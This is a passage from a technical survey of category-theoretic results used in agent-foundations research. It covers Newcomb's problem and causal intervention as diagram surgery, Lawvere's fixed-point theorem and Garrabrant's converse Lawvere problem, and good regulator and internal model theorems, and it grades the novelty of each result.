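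Their main new theorems deal with continuous quantities. A temperature has probability 0 of being exactly 20.3 degrees, so a naive equality check always fails and leaves nothing to normalise. Di Lavore and Román start from any Markov category, formally add observations of fixed values, and prove that conditionals in the original category are enough to compute the normalised result. Dario Stein and Sam Staton had published a similar construction for probabilistic programming in 2021. These theorems are useful for reasoning about measurements, but they aren't needed for a two-valued choice like Newcomb's.

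### Intervention as surgery

The causal theorist's operation already had a categorical form. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, turn a causal graph into a category of string diagrams with one box for each variable. They prove that a Bayesian network, which adds conditional probabilities for each variable to the graph, is the same thing as a structure-preserving functor from this category to tables of conditional probabilities.

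An intervention on a variable is then a functor from the category of diagrams to itself. It replaces the box that produces the variable with one that discards its inputs and outputs a uniformly random value, and it leaves all other boxes unchanged. A randomised trial does this when it assigns treatments by lot.

Jacobs and colleagues use the example of smoking and cancer, which may have a hidden common cause. In their invented data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the hidden cause doesn't affect tar directly. They can therefore isolate the step from smoking to tar, cut the diagram at smoking and put the pieces back together. The cancer rates become 54% with smoking and 25% without, so smoking causes cancer in this example, but the effect is smaller than the difference in the raw data.

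Jacobs and colleagues also give a general condition under which one can compute the effect of an intervention from observed data. It is slightly more general than an earlier condition by Jin Tian and Pearl, because it doesn't restrict each hidden variable to exactly two observed effects. But Tian and Pearl's condition is also necessary for the models it covers, while Jacobs and colleagues prove only that theirs is sufficient. Their key construction also follows Tian and Pearl's.

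To apply the cut to Newcomb's problem, we need a different diagram. In the one above, the choice box has no inputs and is already uniform, so cutting it changes nothing, and the equality check still ties the choice to the prediction. Suppose instead that the player has a disposition, equally likely to be "one box" or "two boxes". She acts on it, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. If we observe her choice, her expected payoff is \$990,000 for one box and \$11,000 for two, as before.

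If we cut the diagram at the choice and then observe the choice, it carries no information about the disposition. The opaque box is full with probability 1/2 either way, so taking one box has an expected value of \$500,000 and taking both, \$501,000. Evidential and causal theorists can thus use the same diagram and both observe the choice, with the causal theorist making the cut first.

The result of the causal calculation depends on how we draw the link between choice and prediction, however. If we remove the disposition and draw a wire from the choice to a 99% accurate prediction, the joint probabilities stay the same. But the cut leaves this wire in place, so the causal calculation also favours taking one box. A causal theorist would reject this diagram because the prediction came before the choice. Probabilities alone can't justify that objection, so the modeller has to supply the causal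 direction.

### What the notation leaves open

In their 2024 paper, Di Lavore and colleagues argue that proper formalisation dispels confusion and may help people reach consensus. Their best examples support this. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door with a goat behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3. If the host instead slips and opens a goat door by accident, switching wins with probability 1/2. The two stories give different programs, so people who agree on what the host did will also agree on the probability of winning.

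In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the two sides can accept the same diagram and every number in it and still disagree about whether to cut. Di Lavore and colleagues write that a formalisation that ignores the correlation is generally accepted to give a wrong answer, but causal theorists recognise the correlation and think it is irrelevant to what the player should do.

The smoking lesion, a standard problem used by the other side of the debate, shows why one might cut. In an imaginary world, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Di Lavore and Román give smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −1,000. For illustration, suppose half the population has the gene, exactly these people get cancer, and 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The wiring is the same as in the disposition diagram, with the gene in place of the disposition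 and cancer in place of the prediction.

| Operation | Newcomb's problem: one box / two boxes | Smoking lesion: refrain / smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the choice | \$990,000 / \$11,000 | −200 / −799 |
| Cut at the choice, then observe it | \$500,000 / \$501,000 | −500 / −499 |

Refraining looks far better if we observe only the choice, although it can't prevent cancer. Di Lavore and Román acknowledge that evidential theory needs careful modelling here. One standard reply, the tickle defence, is that the agent can usually feel her desire to smoke. If the gene influences smoking only through this desire, we can add a wire for the desire and observe it too. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the gene, and smoking comes out ahead by 1. Similarly, in transparent Newcomb with an imperfect predictor, the evidential theorist gives the causal answer and takes both boxes once we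 add an observation that the large box is full.

### Intervening on a computation

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) claims that an agent following this theory, which chooses for all copies of its decision procedure at once, earns more than a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem and more than an evidential one in the smoking lesion. The paper therefore favors the answer in the table's first row for Newcomb's problem and the answer in the second row for the smoking lesion.

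The wiring is the same in both problems, so no rule that depends only on the wiring can produce both answers. The functional theorist also needs to know that the disposition in Newcomb's problem is the output of the player's decision procedure, whereas the gene is not. Once we label the boxes accordingly, cutting the diagrams produces both answers. In Newcomb's problem we cut at the disposition, which leaves the prediction connected to the choice, so one box is still worth \$990,000. In the smoking lesion we cut at the choice.

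A difficulty arises if the predictor runs a copy of the player's program. We can draw the program once and copy its output, or draw it twice with the same input. If the program is deterministic, the copying equation makes these diagrams equal. The cut makes them unequal. In the first diagram, it inserts one random value and copies it, so the prediction always matches the choice. In the second, it inserts two independent random values, which match only half the time. This doesn't affect the theorems of Jacobs and colleagues, whose diagrams don't include an equation for determinism. But a functional theorist needs that equation, because it expresses that copies of a program give the same output.

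We can repair this by replacing the program with a fixed answer instead of a random one, as in Pearl's original definition of an intervention. Copying a fixed answer gives the same result as inserting it twice, so the equation still holds. A functor must treat every occurrence of a box alike, so it changes the player's program and the predictor's copy together, as functional decision theorists want. The categorical framework fits their theory well here, but as with open games, the modeller still has to decide which processes deserve the same label. The framework also doesn't specify how to treat a predictor who reasons about the program without running it.

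### Uptake

On the causal side, *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) derives a general version of Pearl's rules for interventions, and *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) builds on the same tradition. On the evidential side, a completeness theorem for the 2024 language shows that an equation between two programs follows from the language's rules exactly when it holds in every category with copying, discarding and comparing.

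Since then the work has moved away from decision theory. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) is an extended version of the 2023 paper, but its title and abstract don't mention decision theory. Newcomb's problem still appears in the introduction, as an example of ambiguous notation. *Partializations of Markov categories* (2025) uses the 2023 paper within categorical probability, comparing its own definition of conditionals with the earlier one.

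This work has personal and financial links to alignment. The 2023 paper thanks Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, another agent foundations researcher, for discussions, and the Safeguarded AI programme funded work on both the 2024 and 2025 papers. But no alignment paper has turned up so far that uses partial Markov categories to solve a decision problem.

The treatment of evidential theory and the cut both earn grade 2 because they give categorical counterparts to existing operations. The abstract Bayes theorem and the results on exact observations are new, but they are statements about categories, so they don't qualify for grade 4. The condition of Jacobs and colleagues comes closer, since one can state it for causal graphs without mentioning categories. But it fails the second check for grade 4 because the proof carries over a construction that Tian and Pearl had already found with ordinary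 conditional probabilities.

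## Lawvere's fixed-point theorem and agents that model each other

In Newcomb's problem only the predictor has to model the other party. If two agents model each other, each one's behaviour depends on the other's, and so indirectly on its own. Logicians handle loops like this with diagonal arguments, which work by applying a description to itself. In 1969 William Lawvere showed that many famous diagonal arguments are instances of a single theorem about categories.

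### The theorem and its proof

Suppose three programs read each other's source code and then cooperate (C) or defect (D):

| | against P | against Q | against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | C | C | D |
| **Q** | D | D | C |
| **R** | C | D | C |

Each row is a policy, meaning a function from programs to moves. The diagonal of the table is C, D, C, so the policy "do the opposite of what your opponent does against itself" is D, C, D. None of the three programs follows this policy, because each makes the wrong move against itself. A fourth program couldn't follow it either, because it would also make the wrong move against itself.

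Let $E(a, x)$ be the entry in row $a$ and column $x$ of a table whose rows and columns are labeled by the elements of a set $A$ and whose entries come from a set $B$. By Lawvere's theorem, if every function from $A$ to $B$ appears as a row, then every function $g: B \to B$ has a fixed point, an element $b$ with $g(b) = b$.

To prove this, let $h(x) = g(E(x, x))$. By assumption some row $a$ is equal to $h$. Reading that row in its own column gives

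$$E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),$$

so $E(a, a)$ is a fixed point of $g$.

Swapping C and D has no fixed point, so no table of programs with these two moves contains every policy. Cantor's theorem follows in the same way. A subset of $A$ corresponds to a function from $A$ to $\{0, 1\}$ that gives 1 for members and 0 for everything else. If some map from $A$ reached every subset, its table would contain every such function, and swapping 0 and 1 would have a fixed point, which it does not.

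For ordinary sets, the theorem is useful only for such impossibility proofs. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) shows that a table can contain every function from $A$ to $B$ as a row only if $A$ is non-empty and $B$ has exactly one element. Any larger $B$ has a function to itself with no fixed point. But other categories allow fewer functions, so a table needs fewer rows to contain them all.

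The categorical version needs a cartesian closed category, which has products, a one-point object 1, and, for any two objects $A$ and $B$, an object $B^A$ that stands for the arrows from $A$ to $B$. A point of an object $X$ is an arrow $1 \to X$, which for sets is an element. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* calls an arrow $A \to B^A$ point-surjective if every point of $B^A$ is the image of a point of $A$. By Lawvere's theorem, if such an arrow exists, every arrow $B \to B$ fixes some point of $B$. The proof is the calculation above, with an arrow $A \to A \times A$ doing the copying.

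### Gödel, Tarski and what the unification adds

In logic the table consists of sentences. We number all formulas of arithmetic. The rows are formulas with one free variable, the columns are the numbers of these formulas, and the entry is the sentence we get by putting the column's number into the row's formula. On the diagonal, each formula talks about its own number. This leads to the diagonal lemma. If a theory $T$ includes ordinary arithmetic, then for every formula $\alpha$ with one free variable there is a sentence $G$ such that $T$ proves

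$$G \leftrightarrow \alpha(\ulcorner G \urcorner),$$

where $\ulcorner G \urcorner$ is the number of $G$.

For Tarski's theorem, suppose $T$ could define truth for its own sentences, and let $\alpha$ mean "is not true". $T$ would then prove that $G$ holds exactly when it doesn't, so $T$ would be inconsistent. For Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, let $\alpha$ mean "has no proof in $T$". If $T$ proved $G$, it would also prove that $G$ has a proof, because proofs can be checked mechanically, and this would contradict $G$. A consistent $T$ therefore doesn't prove $G$. To show that $T$ doesn't refute $G$ either, Higuchi needs to assume that whenever $T$ proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, such a number does exist.

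Lawvere's theorem doesn't fit exactly. If $B$ is the natural choice, the set of sentences up to provable equivalence, then $\alpha$ doesn't always define a map from $B$ to itself, because equivalent sentences have different numbers and $\alpha$ may hold of one number and not the other. Higuchi avoids this by working with the numbers directly. Gödel's proof also has to show that arithmetic can express substitution and provability, which is most of the work in it and has no counterpart in Lawvere's proof.

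All these theorems were proved decades before 1969, and the part they share is only two lines long. For the theorems, the unification is a restatement (grade 1). Its main benefit is to isolate the one assumption that matters, that the table contains every row. This explains why self-reference sometimes produces a contradiction and sometimes something useful. Higuchi gives an example where the assumption holds and $B$ has more than one element. Its objects are sets of natural numbers, and its functions are those that need only finitely many elements of the input to produce any given element of the output. One can encode every such function as a set of natural numbers, so the table is complete, and every such function has a fixed point.

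The theorem also shows that the usual diagonal argument against a complete table produces no contradiction if every permitted map $B \to B$ has a fixed point. Garrabrant's problem starts from this case.

### A space of agents with every policy

In March 2017 Garrabrant asked whether there is a topological space $X$ with a continuous surjection

$$f: X \to [0,1]^X,$$

where $[0,1]^X$ is the space of continuous functions from $X$ to the interval $[0,1]$. He called this the converse Lawvere problem. The points of $X$ are agents. Each agent reads another agent's source code and then cooperates with some probability, so its policy is a function from $X$ to $[0,1]$. The map $f$ assigns each agent its policy, and $f_A(B)$ is the probability that $A$ cooperates with $B$. Surjectivity means that some agent carries out each continuous policy. Continuity means that a small change in an agent makes only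 a small change in its behaviour.

No such $X$ can exist when the only moves are C and D, as we have seen. Allowing probabilities removes the obstacle, because every continuous map from $[0,1]$ to itself has a graph that crosses the diagonal, and so has a fixed point. The agent that does the opposite of what its opponent does against the opponent's own copy now cooperates with its own copy with probability 1/2. The obstacle returns if we replace the interval with a circle, since a rotation moves every point. So any construction of $X$ that would also work for a circle must contain a mistake.

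No agent in $X$ could always play the best reply in matching pennies. The best reply is tails if the opponent plays heads slightly less than half the time and heads if the opponent plays it slightly more than half the time, and a continuous policy can't make this jump.

Seven months later Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, asked for a stronger property. He calls $f$ ubiquitous if every continuous map $g: X \to [0,1]^X$ agrees with $f$ at some point. A ubiquitous map is automatically surjective, because $g$ can be constant. It also guarantees a "true FairBot", an agent $FB$ that treats every opponent exactly as the opponent treats it:

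$$f_{FB}(A) = f_A(FB) \quad \text{for every } A.$$

To find an agent that treats each agent $A$ as $A$ treats it, let $g_B$ be the policy of treating each $A$ as $A$ treats $B$. The map that sends $B$ to $g_B$ is continuous, so by ubiquity it agrees at some agent $B$ with $f$, which sends each agent to its policy. The policy of this $B$ is therefore $g_B$.

The FairBot that searches for proofs is fair in a weaker sense, since it can defect against an opponent that cooperates. Garrabrant also constructs an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability $1 - p$ when its opponent cooperates with probability $p$. A match between FairBot and UnfairBot would be paradoxical if they had to choose definite moves, but with probabilities, each cooperates half the time. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, any probability of cooperation satisfies the equation above, so ubiquity doesn't guarantee that the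 two cooperate. Two proof-based FairBots do cooperate, by Martin Löb's theorem about provability.

Garrabrant also had a mathematical motive, which was to connect two families of theorems. Löb's theorem belongs with the diagonal arguments, while the existence of Nash equilibria depends on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem or Kakutani's generalisation of it. If $X$ existed, Lawvere's theorem would connect the two families by proving Brouwer's theorem for the interval.

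### Partial answers and a doubtful refutation

Sam Eisenstat showed that $f$ can't be a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous map with a continuous inverse. If it were, the proof of Lawvere's theorem would give a fixed point that depends continuously on the map $g: [0,1] \to [0,1]$, and there is no continuous way to choose one. For example, an S-shaped graph can cross the diagonal three times. If we lower the graph far enough, only the lowest crossing remains, and if we raise it far enough, only the highest does. Any choice of fixed point therefore has to jump somewhere as the graph rises.

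The same argument rules out any surjection with a continuous right inverse, that is, a continuous way of choosing an agent for each policy. It therefore rules out the method of Higuchi's example, which encodes functions this way.

David Simmons used an argument about precision to rule out several classes of spaces. No metric space solves the problem if all the functions must be uniformly continuous, which means that the input precision they need for a given output precision is the same everywhere. For any candidate table, Simmons builds a policy that needs more precise input than the table does, so it can't be one of the rows. This version matters for agents with limited resources, because an agent that can use only a fixed amount of computation per digit of output must have a uniformly continuous policy. Simmons also ruled out locally compact Polish spaces, which include Euclidean spaces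 of every finite dimension. Armstrong first thought that the real line with the whole numbers removed was a solution, but then found the mistake and argued that no manifold, or countable union of manifolds, can work.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims a complete negative answer. The announcement, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, mentions tools from set theory and from reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms theorems need. McCallum assumes that a suitable space and surjection exist, and then considers only a restricted collection of real numbers that contains everything computable from its members. The proof of Lawvere's theorem is constructive, so it should produce fixed points within this collection. McCallum claims, however, that some continuous map from $[0,1]$ to itself has no fixed point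 there.

That last claim is false. If the map $h$ fixes some rational number, the collection contains this number. If it doesn't, we can compute whether $h(r)$ is above or below $r$ for each rational $r$, so we can find a fixed point in the collection by repeatedly halving the interval. Maps of the kind McCallum needs exist for a square, where halving doesn't work, but a surjection onto the functions from $X$ to a square is a different problem.

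McCallum also tries to derive Brouwer's theorem from a version of Lawvere's with two topologies on the same set of agents. This derivation fails Garrabrant's test with the circle. It covers a class of "nice" spaces that are contractible (they can be shrunk continuously to a point), but McCallum states that the proof makes no essential use of contractibility. The circle satisfies every other condition, so the proof would also show, falsely, that every continuous map from the circle to itself has a fixed point. No valid answer to Garrabrant's original question has turned up, so it still appears to be open.

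### Reflective oracles and countable reals

Eisenstat found a solution "in spirit" in November 2017 by replacing continuous functions with computable ones. He used reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues had introduced in 2015 to model agents that reason about equally powerful agents. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", even when the program itself calls the oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the answer must be yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

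This freedom avoids the obvious paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues used Kakutani's theorem to show that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

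In Eisenstat's version the agents are programs, numbered $0, 1, 2, \dots$, and program $i$ cooperates with program $n$ by outputting 1 on input $n$. Because some programs never halt, and so don't define a policy, Eisenstat replaces each program with one that almost surely halts. The new program uses the oracle to find the binary digits of the probability that the old one outputs 1, then outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. If the old program always halted, the new one has the same output probabilities. The resulting table contains every policy that a program can compute with the oracle. Eisenstat also proves ubiquity, using Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that every computable way of transforming programs leaves some program's behaviour unchanged.

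True FairBots therefore exist among programs with a reflective oracle, as Garrabrant had already noted. He thought reflective oracles might offer everything he wanted from $X$ except simplicity. Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem from his table, but he points out that this is circular, because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem.

Eisenstat expected that one could restate his result in a proper cartesian closed category, probably something like a topos, a category enough like sets that one can do most constructive mathematics inside it. In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) built a topos with the corresponding property for a different purpose, without citing any alignment research. In their topos, the natural numbers map onto the real numbers. They also map onto $[0,1]^{\mathbb{N}}$, the functions from the natural numbers to the interval, so the natural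 numbers solve the converse Lawvere problem there.

The construction starts from a sequence of real numbers discovered by Joseph Miller. A program may consult an oracle that encodes the sequence, but it counts as computing a real number only if it produces the same number for every encoding. If program number $n$ computes a real number between 0 and 1 in this sense, that number is the $n$th term of Miller's sequence. Cantor's method for finding a missing number fails because its result depends on the encoding. Bauer and Hanson build a topos in which only computations that work for every encoding count, so the sequence contains every real number in the interval.

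Lawvere's theorem then gives Brouwer's theorem inside the topos in a few lines, for cubes of every finite dimension and for the infinite-dimensional cube. Bauer and Hanson use the two-dimensional case to prove that if countably many open intervals with rational endpoints cover $[0,1]$, then finitely many of them do. Lawvere's theorem really is used to produce fixed points here. But Miller's sequence, like a reflective oracle, comes from a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem, so the hardest step again relies on a topological theorem.

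The converse Lawvere problem gets grade 2. The question came from category theory, because Lawvere's theorem suggested representing a complete set of policies as a surjection onto a space of functions. Most of the answers used topology and computability. Eisenstat's result on homeomorphisms formally fits grade 4 if nobody had proved it earlier, but it fails the second check because one can write out the diagonal construction directly in two lines. The topos fits grade 4 better, since before it nobody knew whether constructive mathematics without the axiom of countable choice could prove the real numbers uncountable. However, that is a result in logic, and nobody has yet used it to prove anything about agents.

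## Regulator theorems: when a controller must contain a model

Lawvere's theorem concerns agents that already have descriptions of one another. Alignment theorists also ask when a system must have a model of its surroundings. If good behaviour required such a model, engineers could look for it inside an AI system and check what the system predicts, instead of relying only on tests of its behaviour. Work in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seems to establish this requirement. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove the statement in its title and concludes that the brain, if it regulates well, must learn by forming models of its environment.

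### The good regulator theorem

Suppose a system is in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$. The regulator responds with action $r$ with probability $p(r \mid s)$, and a fixed function of $r$ and $s$ determines the outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z),$$

as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a function $h$ from states to actions.

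For the proof, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes randomises between two actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one makes the distribution more uneven and so lowers the entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. So in each state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of them and drop the rest, which gives the function $h$.

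For example, suppose frost and mild weather are equally likely, and a heater raises a room's temperature from 10 to 20 degrees in frost and from 20 to 30 in mild weather. A regulator that switches the heater on exactly when there is frost keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is zero, and the regulator's action mirrors the weather.

Now suppose the heater is broken and the room stays at 20 degrees in any weather. Every regulator is then optimal, including one that flips the switch at random. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these "unnecessarily complex". If we remove the randomness, we may get a switch that is always off. Its position is a constant function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather.

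The theorem is therefore much weaker than the slogan. It covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and "model" means only that the action is a function of the state. In the proof, the regulator also responds to the state directly, so it never has to infer the state from anything else. Low entropy need not be good either, since a regulator that holds the room at exactly 5 degrees achieves it. Conant and Ashby knew that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definition of a model, but they thought their case was worth stating. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) describes their result as "correct but trivial".

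### A repair without categories

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) first drops the assumption that the regulator sees the system's state. The regulator sees only some data $x$ and wants to maximise expected utility. The best action then depends on $x$ only through the posterior $P(S \mid x)$, the probabilities of the system's states given the data. A regulator without needless variation therefore responds in the same way to any two pieces of data with the same posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a similar result for regulators that minimise entropy, and adds that such theorems concern only inputs and outputs. A lookup table with the right entries gives the same outputs as a regulator that calculates the posterior.

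Wentworth's main theorem does concern the inside of the regulator. The regulator receives information in two rounds, first $x$ and then $y$, and between them it keeps only a summary $M(x)$. The theorem assumes that the regulator acts optimally and that the summary contains as little information as optimal action allows. It also assumes that the second round can pose a sufficiently rich set of problems. For any two pieces of data with different posteriors, some $y$ must make different actions best. Under these conditions,

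$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

To simplify the proof, Wentworth assumes a unique optimal strategy. If $x$ and $x'$ have the same posterior, the same action is best for every $y$. Distinguishing them would waste memory, so a minimal summary $M$ is the same for both. If they have different posteriors, some $y$ requires different actions. The regulator chooses its action using only $M$ and $y$, so $M$ must differ between $x$ and $x'$.

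A greenhouse controller, for example, might receive a forecast in the afternoon and the price of heating at night. Frost would cost 10 if the greenhouse weren't heated. The forecasts "clear" and "hazy" both mean a 20% chance of frost, and "north wind" means 60%. If the price is always 1, heating pays after every forecast, and the controller needs no memory. If the price can also be 4, heating at that price pays only after "north wind". The controller must then store whether the forecast was "north wind", but a minimal memory does not distinguish "clear" from "hazy".

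This is close to what alignment theorists want, because it shows when a system must store a model and what the model must contain. But an engineer who inspected the controller's memory would find a single bit that looks nothing like "60%", and she could interpret it only if she already knew what the forecasts meant. Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem does not specify the encoding. Minimal memory is also a strong assumption, since a trained neural network may store much more than it needs.

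### The internal model principle

An ordinary thermostat responds to the weather only after the weather has changed the temperature. Conant and Ashby considered such error control inferior, because the regulator can correct an error only after it occurs. A separate result, the internal model principle, applies to error control. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in the 1970s. If a controller completely cancels a class of disturbances, and continues to do so when the parameters of the controlled system change slightly, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances.

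The simplest case is a room that loses heat at an unknown constant rate. The controller measures only the gap between the room's temperature and the target. To keep that gap at zero, the heater must supply exactly as much heat as the room loses, but the controller's input is then zero whatever the rate of loss. The controller therefore needs an integrator, which is a stored quantity that can take any value and stays constant while the input is zero. The integrator then follows the same law as the heat loss, since both are constant.

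Wonham later gave an abstract version, which *the internal model principle a straightforward explanation* presents using only sets and functions. Let $\alpha$ advance the joint state of controller and environment by one step, and let $\gamma$ pick out the controller's part of the joint state. The system stays within a set $X^+$ of good states. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current one, since there is no error for it to react to.
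- No two states in $X^+$ produce the same endless sequence of controller states.

It follows that $\gamma$ is one-to-one on $X^+$, so the controller's state determines the environment's. To see this, suppose $\gamma(x) = \gamma(x')$. By the first assumption, the controller states also agree at every later step, so both joint states produce the same sequence. By the second assumption, $x = x'$.

Suppose four machines in a workshop run in turn, and machines 1 and 3 give off heat. A cooler alternates between on and off. If it is out of phase with the machines, a temperature sensor makes it wait one step. Once it is in phase, it keeps alternating without any signal from the sensor. The second assumption fails at first, because the cooler does the same thing whether machine 1 or machine 3 is running. To satisfy it, we have to merge these two into "hot machine" and the others into "cold machine".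 We can then infer from the cooler's state which kind of machine is running.

A reader of the explanation objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The reply was that this is about right, but that Wonham considers the assumptions natural for a working controller. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025) questions this. Many controllers keep correcting small errors even when things are going well, which violates the first assumption. The principle also covers only good states, whereas an agent that wants to leave a bad state also needs a model of that state. Finally, the controller's "model" need not respond to the world. Two accurate clocks in different towns satisfy the conditions, but if someone moves the hands of one, the other doesn't change.

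*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) gives a stranger example. High and low waves alternate on a shore. If the first wave is high, it throws a radioactive rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock's position shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its declining radioactivity shows how much time has passed. Together they determine whether the current wave is high or low, so the rock qualifies as a model of the waves, although it controls nothing. Thobani argues that a real internal model must make predictions that represent features of the world and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

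### From models to beliefs

Category theorists approached the problem through belief. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we may interpret the states of a physical system as beliefs about something outside it. An interpretation map $\psi$ assigns each state of the system a probability distribution over a hidden variable. If an input $s$ moves the system from state $m$ to state $m'$, consistency requires that

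$$\psi(m') = \text{the Bayesian posterior of } \psi(m) \text{ given } s.$$

For example, we can interpret a counter that records heads and tails as having beliefs about a coin's bias. If we attribute a uniform prior to it, its expected probability of heads is 2/3 after three heads and one tail, and 5/7 after another head. We could also attribute to it a prior more concentrated around 1/2, which gives 4/7 and then 3/5. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the counter makes one more correct than the other.

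Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connect these maps to control theory. They define a model as a map from one system to another that covers all of the second system's states and inputs and respects the dynamics of both. For systems without inputs, with dynamics $\alpha$ on $X$ and $\beta$ on $M$, this is a surjective function $\mu: X \to M$ with

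$$\mu(\alpha(x)) = \beta(\mu(x)).$$

In the workshop, $\mu$ sends machines 1 and 3 to "on" and machines 2 and 4 to "off".

Baltieri and colleagues' version of the principle assumes that the whole system always ends up in good states, and that the controller then ignores its inputs. Under these assumptions, the controller is a model of the whole system, including itself. To conclude that it models the environment alone, Hepburn and Wonham also assumed that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this additional assumption hard to justify in practice.

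Their main theorem turns any model of a system without inputs into an interpretation. The belief attached to a state $m$ is the set of all states that the model doesn't distinguish,

$$\psi(m) = \{x : \mu(x) = m\}.$$

These beliefs are possibilistic, meaning they list what may be true without assigning probabilities. When the cooler is on, it "believes" that machine 1 or 3 is running, and one step later it "believes" that machine 2 or 4 is.

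The belief updates correctly only relative to a blurred version of the dynamics, in which any state that the model can't distinguish from $\alpha(x)$ may follow $x$. In the workshop, machine 2 or machine 4 may then follow machine 1. Learning that machine 1 was running would not help predict the next machine, so the cooler can ignore this information and still count as a Bayesian reasoner. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that this Bayesian reasoning is simplistic, since observations never affect the posterior.

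Their proof uses string diagrams in a Markov category of sets and relations, along with a general property of such categories called positivity. But one can check the update directly:

$$\bigcup_{x \in \psi(m)} \{x' : \mu(x') = \mu(\alpha(x))\} = \{x' : \mu(x') = \beta(m)\} = \psi(\beta(m)).$$

The first equality uses only the definition of a model. It also shows that every $x$ in $\psi(m)$ has the same possible successors, which is why observing $x$ makes no difference. The categorical proof might generalise more easily, but sets and functions are enough for this theorem.

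Category theory contributed more to the definition of a map between systems. The workshop as a whole has no inputs, while the cooler has an input from the sensor. If a map could only send inputs to inputs, it would have to assign the cooler one fixed sensor reading. Baltieri and colleagues let the assigned input also depend on the state, an idea they take from categorical systems theory. The map can then send each state of the workshop to the reading the cooler receives in that state, so a closed system can have a map to one of its open parts.

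### Beliefs for every regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the assumptions of the internal model principle. The agent's state determines its action, the environment responds with a new state and a sensor reading, and the reading updates the agent's state. An observer chooses a set $G$ of good pairs (agent state, environment state). The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ of pairs that the system never leaves once it has entered it. The observer then defines

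$$\psi(x) = \{y : (x, y) \in R\}, \qquad \varphi(x) = \{y : (x, y) \in G\}.$$

The first set contains the environment states that the agent in state $x$ considers possible, and the second contains those that satisfy its goals.

To update the belief $\psi(x)$, one starts from the environment states in it, finds the states that could follow the agent's action, and keeps those that fit the sensor reading. The new belief must include all of these, but it may include others, since the agent is allowed to forget. By the theorem, the agent is a good regulator with sets $G$ and $R$ exactly when three conditions hold: its beliefs update consistently, $\psi(x) \subseteq \varphi(x)$ for every $x$, and at least one belief is non-empty.

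For example, let a thermostat have two states, on and off. Each step raises the temperature by one degree if the heater is on and lowers it by one if it is off. The sensor then reads "warm" at 20 degrees or above and "cold" below 20, and the thermostat switches off if the reading is "warm" and on if it is "cold". Let $G$ contain all pairs of a thermostat state and a temperature from 18 to 21, and let $R$ contain the pairs in which the thermostat is on at 18 or 19 degrees or off at 20 or 21.

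| State | Belief | Possible after one step | Reading "cold" | Reading "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 18 or 19 | 19 or 20 | 19; new belief 18 or 19 | 20; new belief 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | 19; new belief 18 or 19 | 20; new belief 20 or 21 |

The internal model principle doesn't cover this thermostat over the whole range, because the thermostat needs its sensor even when the temperature is good. When on, it stays on at 18 degrees but switches off at 19. The new theorem does apply, and the sensor affects the beliefs. However, the observer could also have chosen the smaller set $R$ that pairs "on" only with 19 and "off" only with 20, which the system also never leaves. The observer would then describe the same thermostat as always certain of the temperature.

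The proof mostly unfolds the definitions. The system never leaves $R$ exactly when every pair in $R$ leads to another pair in $R$, which is what consistent updating requires of $\psi$. $R$ is non-empty exactly when some belief is non-empty, and it lies inside $G$ exactly when every belief lies inside the corresponding goal. Virgo and colleagues use a string diagram to illustrate how agent and environment interact, but prove the theorem with ordinary sets and functions.

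### Does everything have a model?

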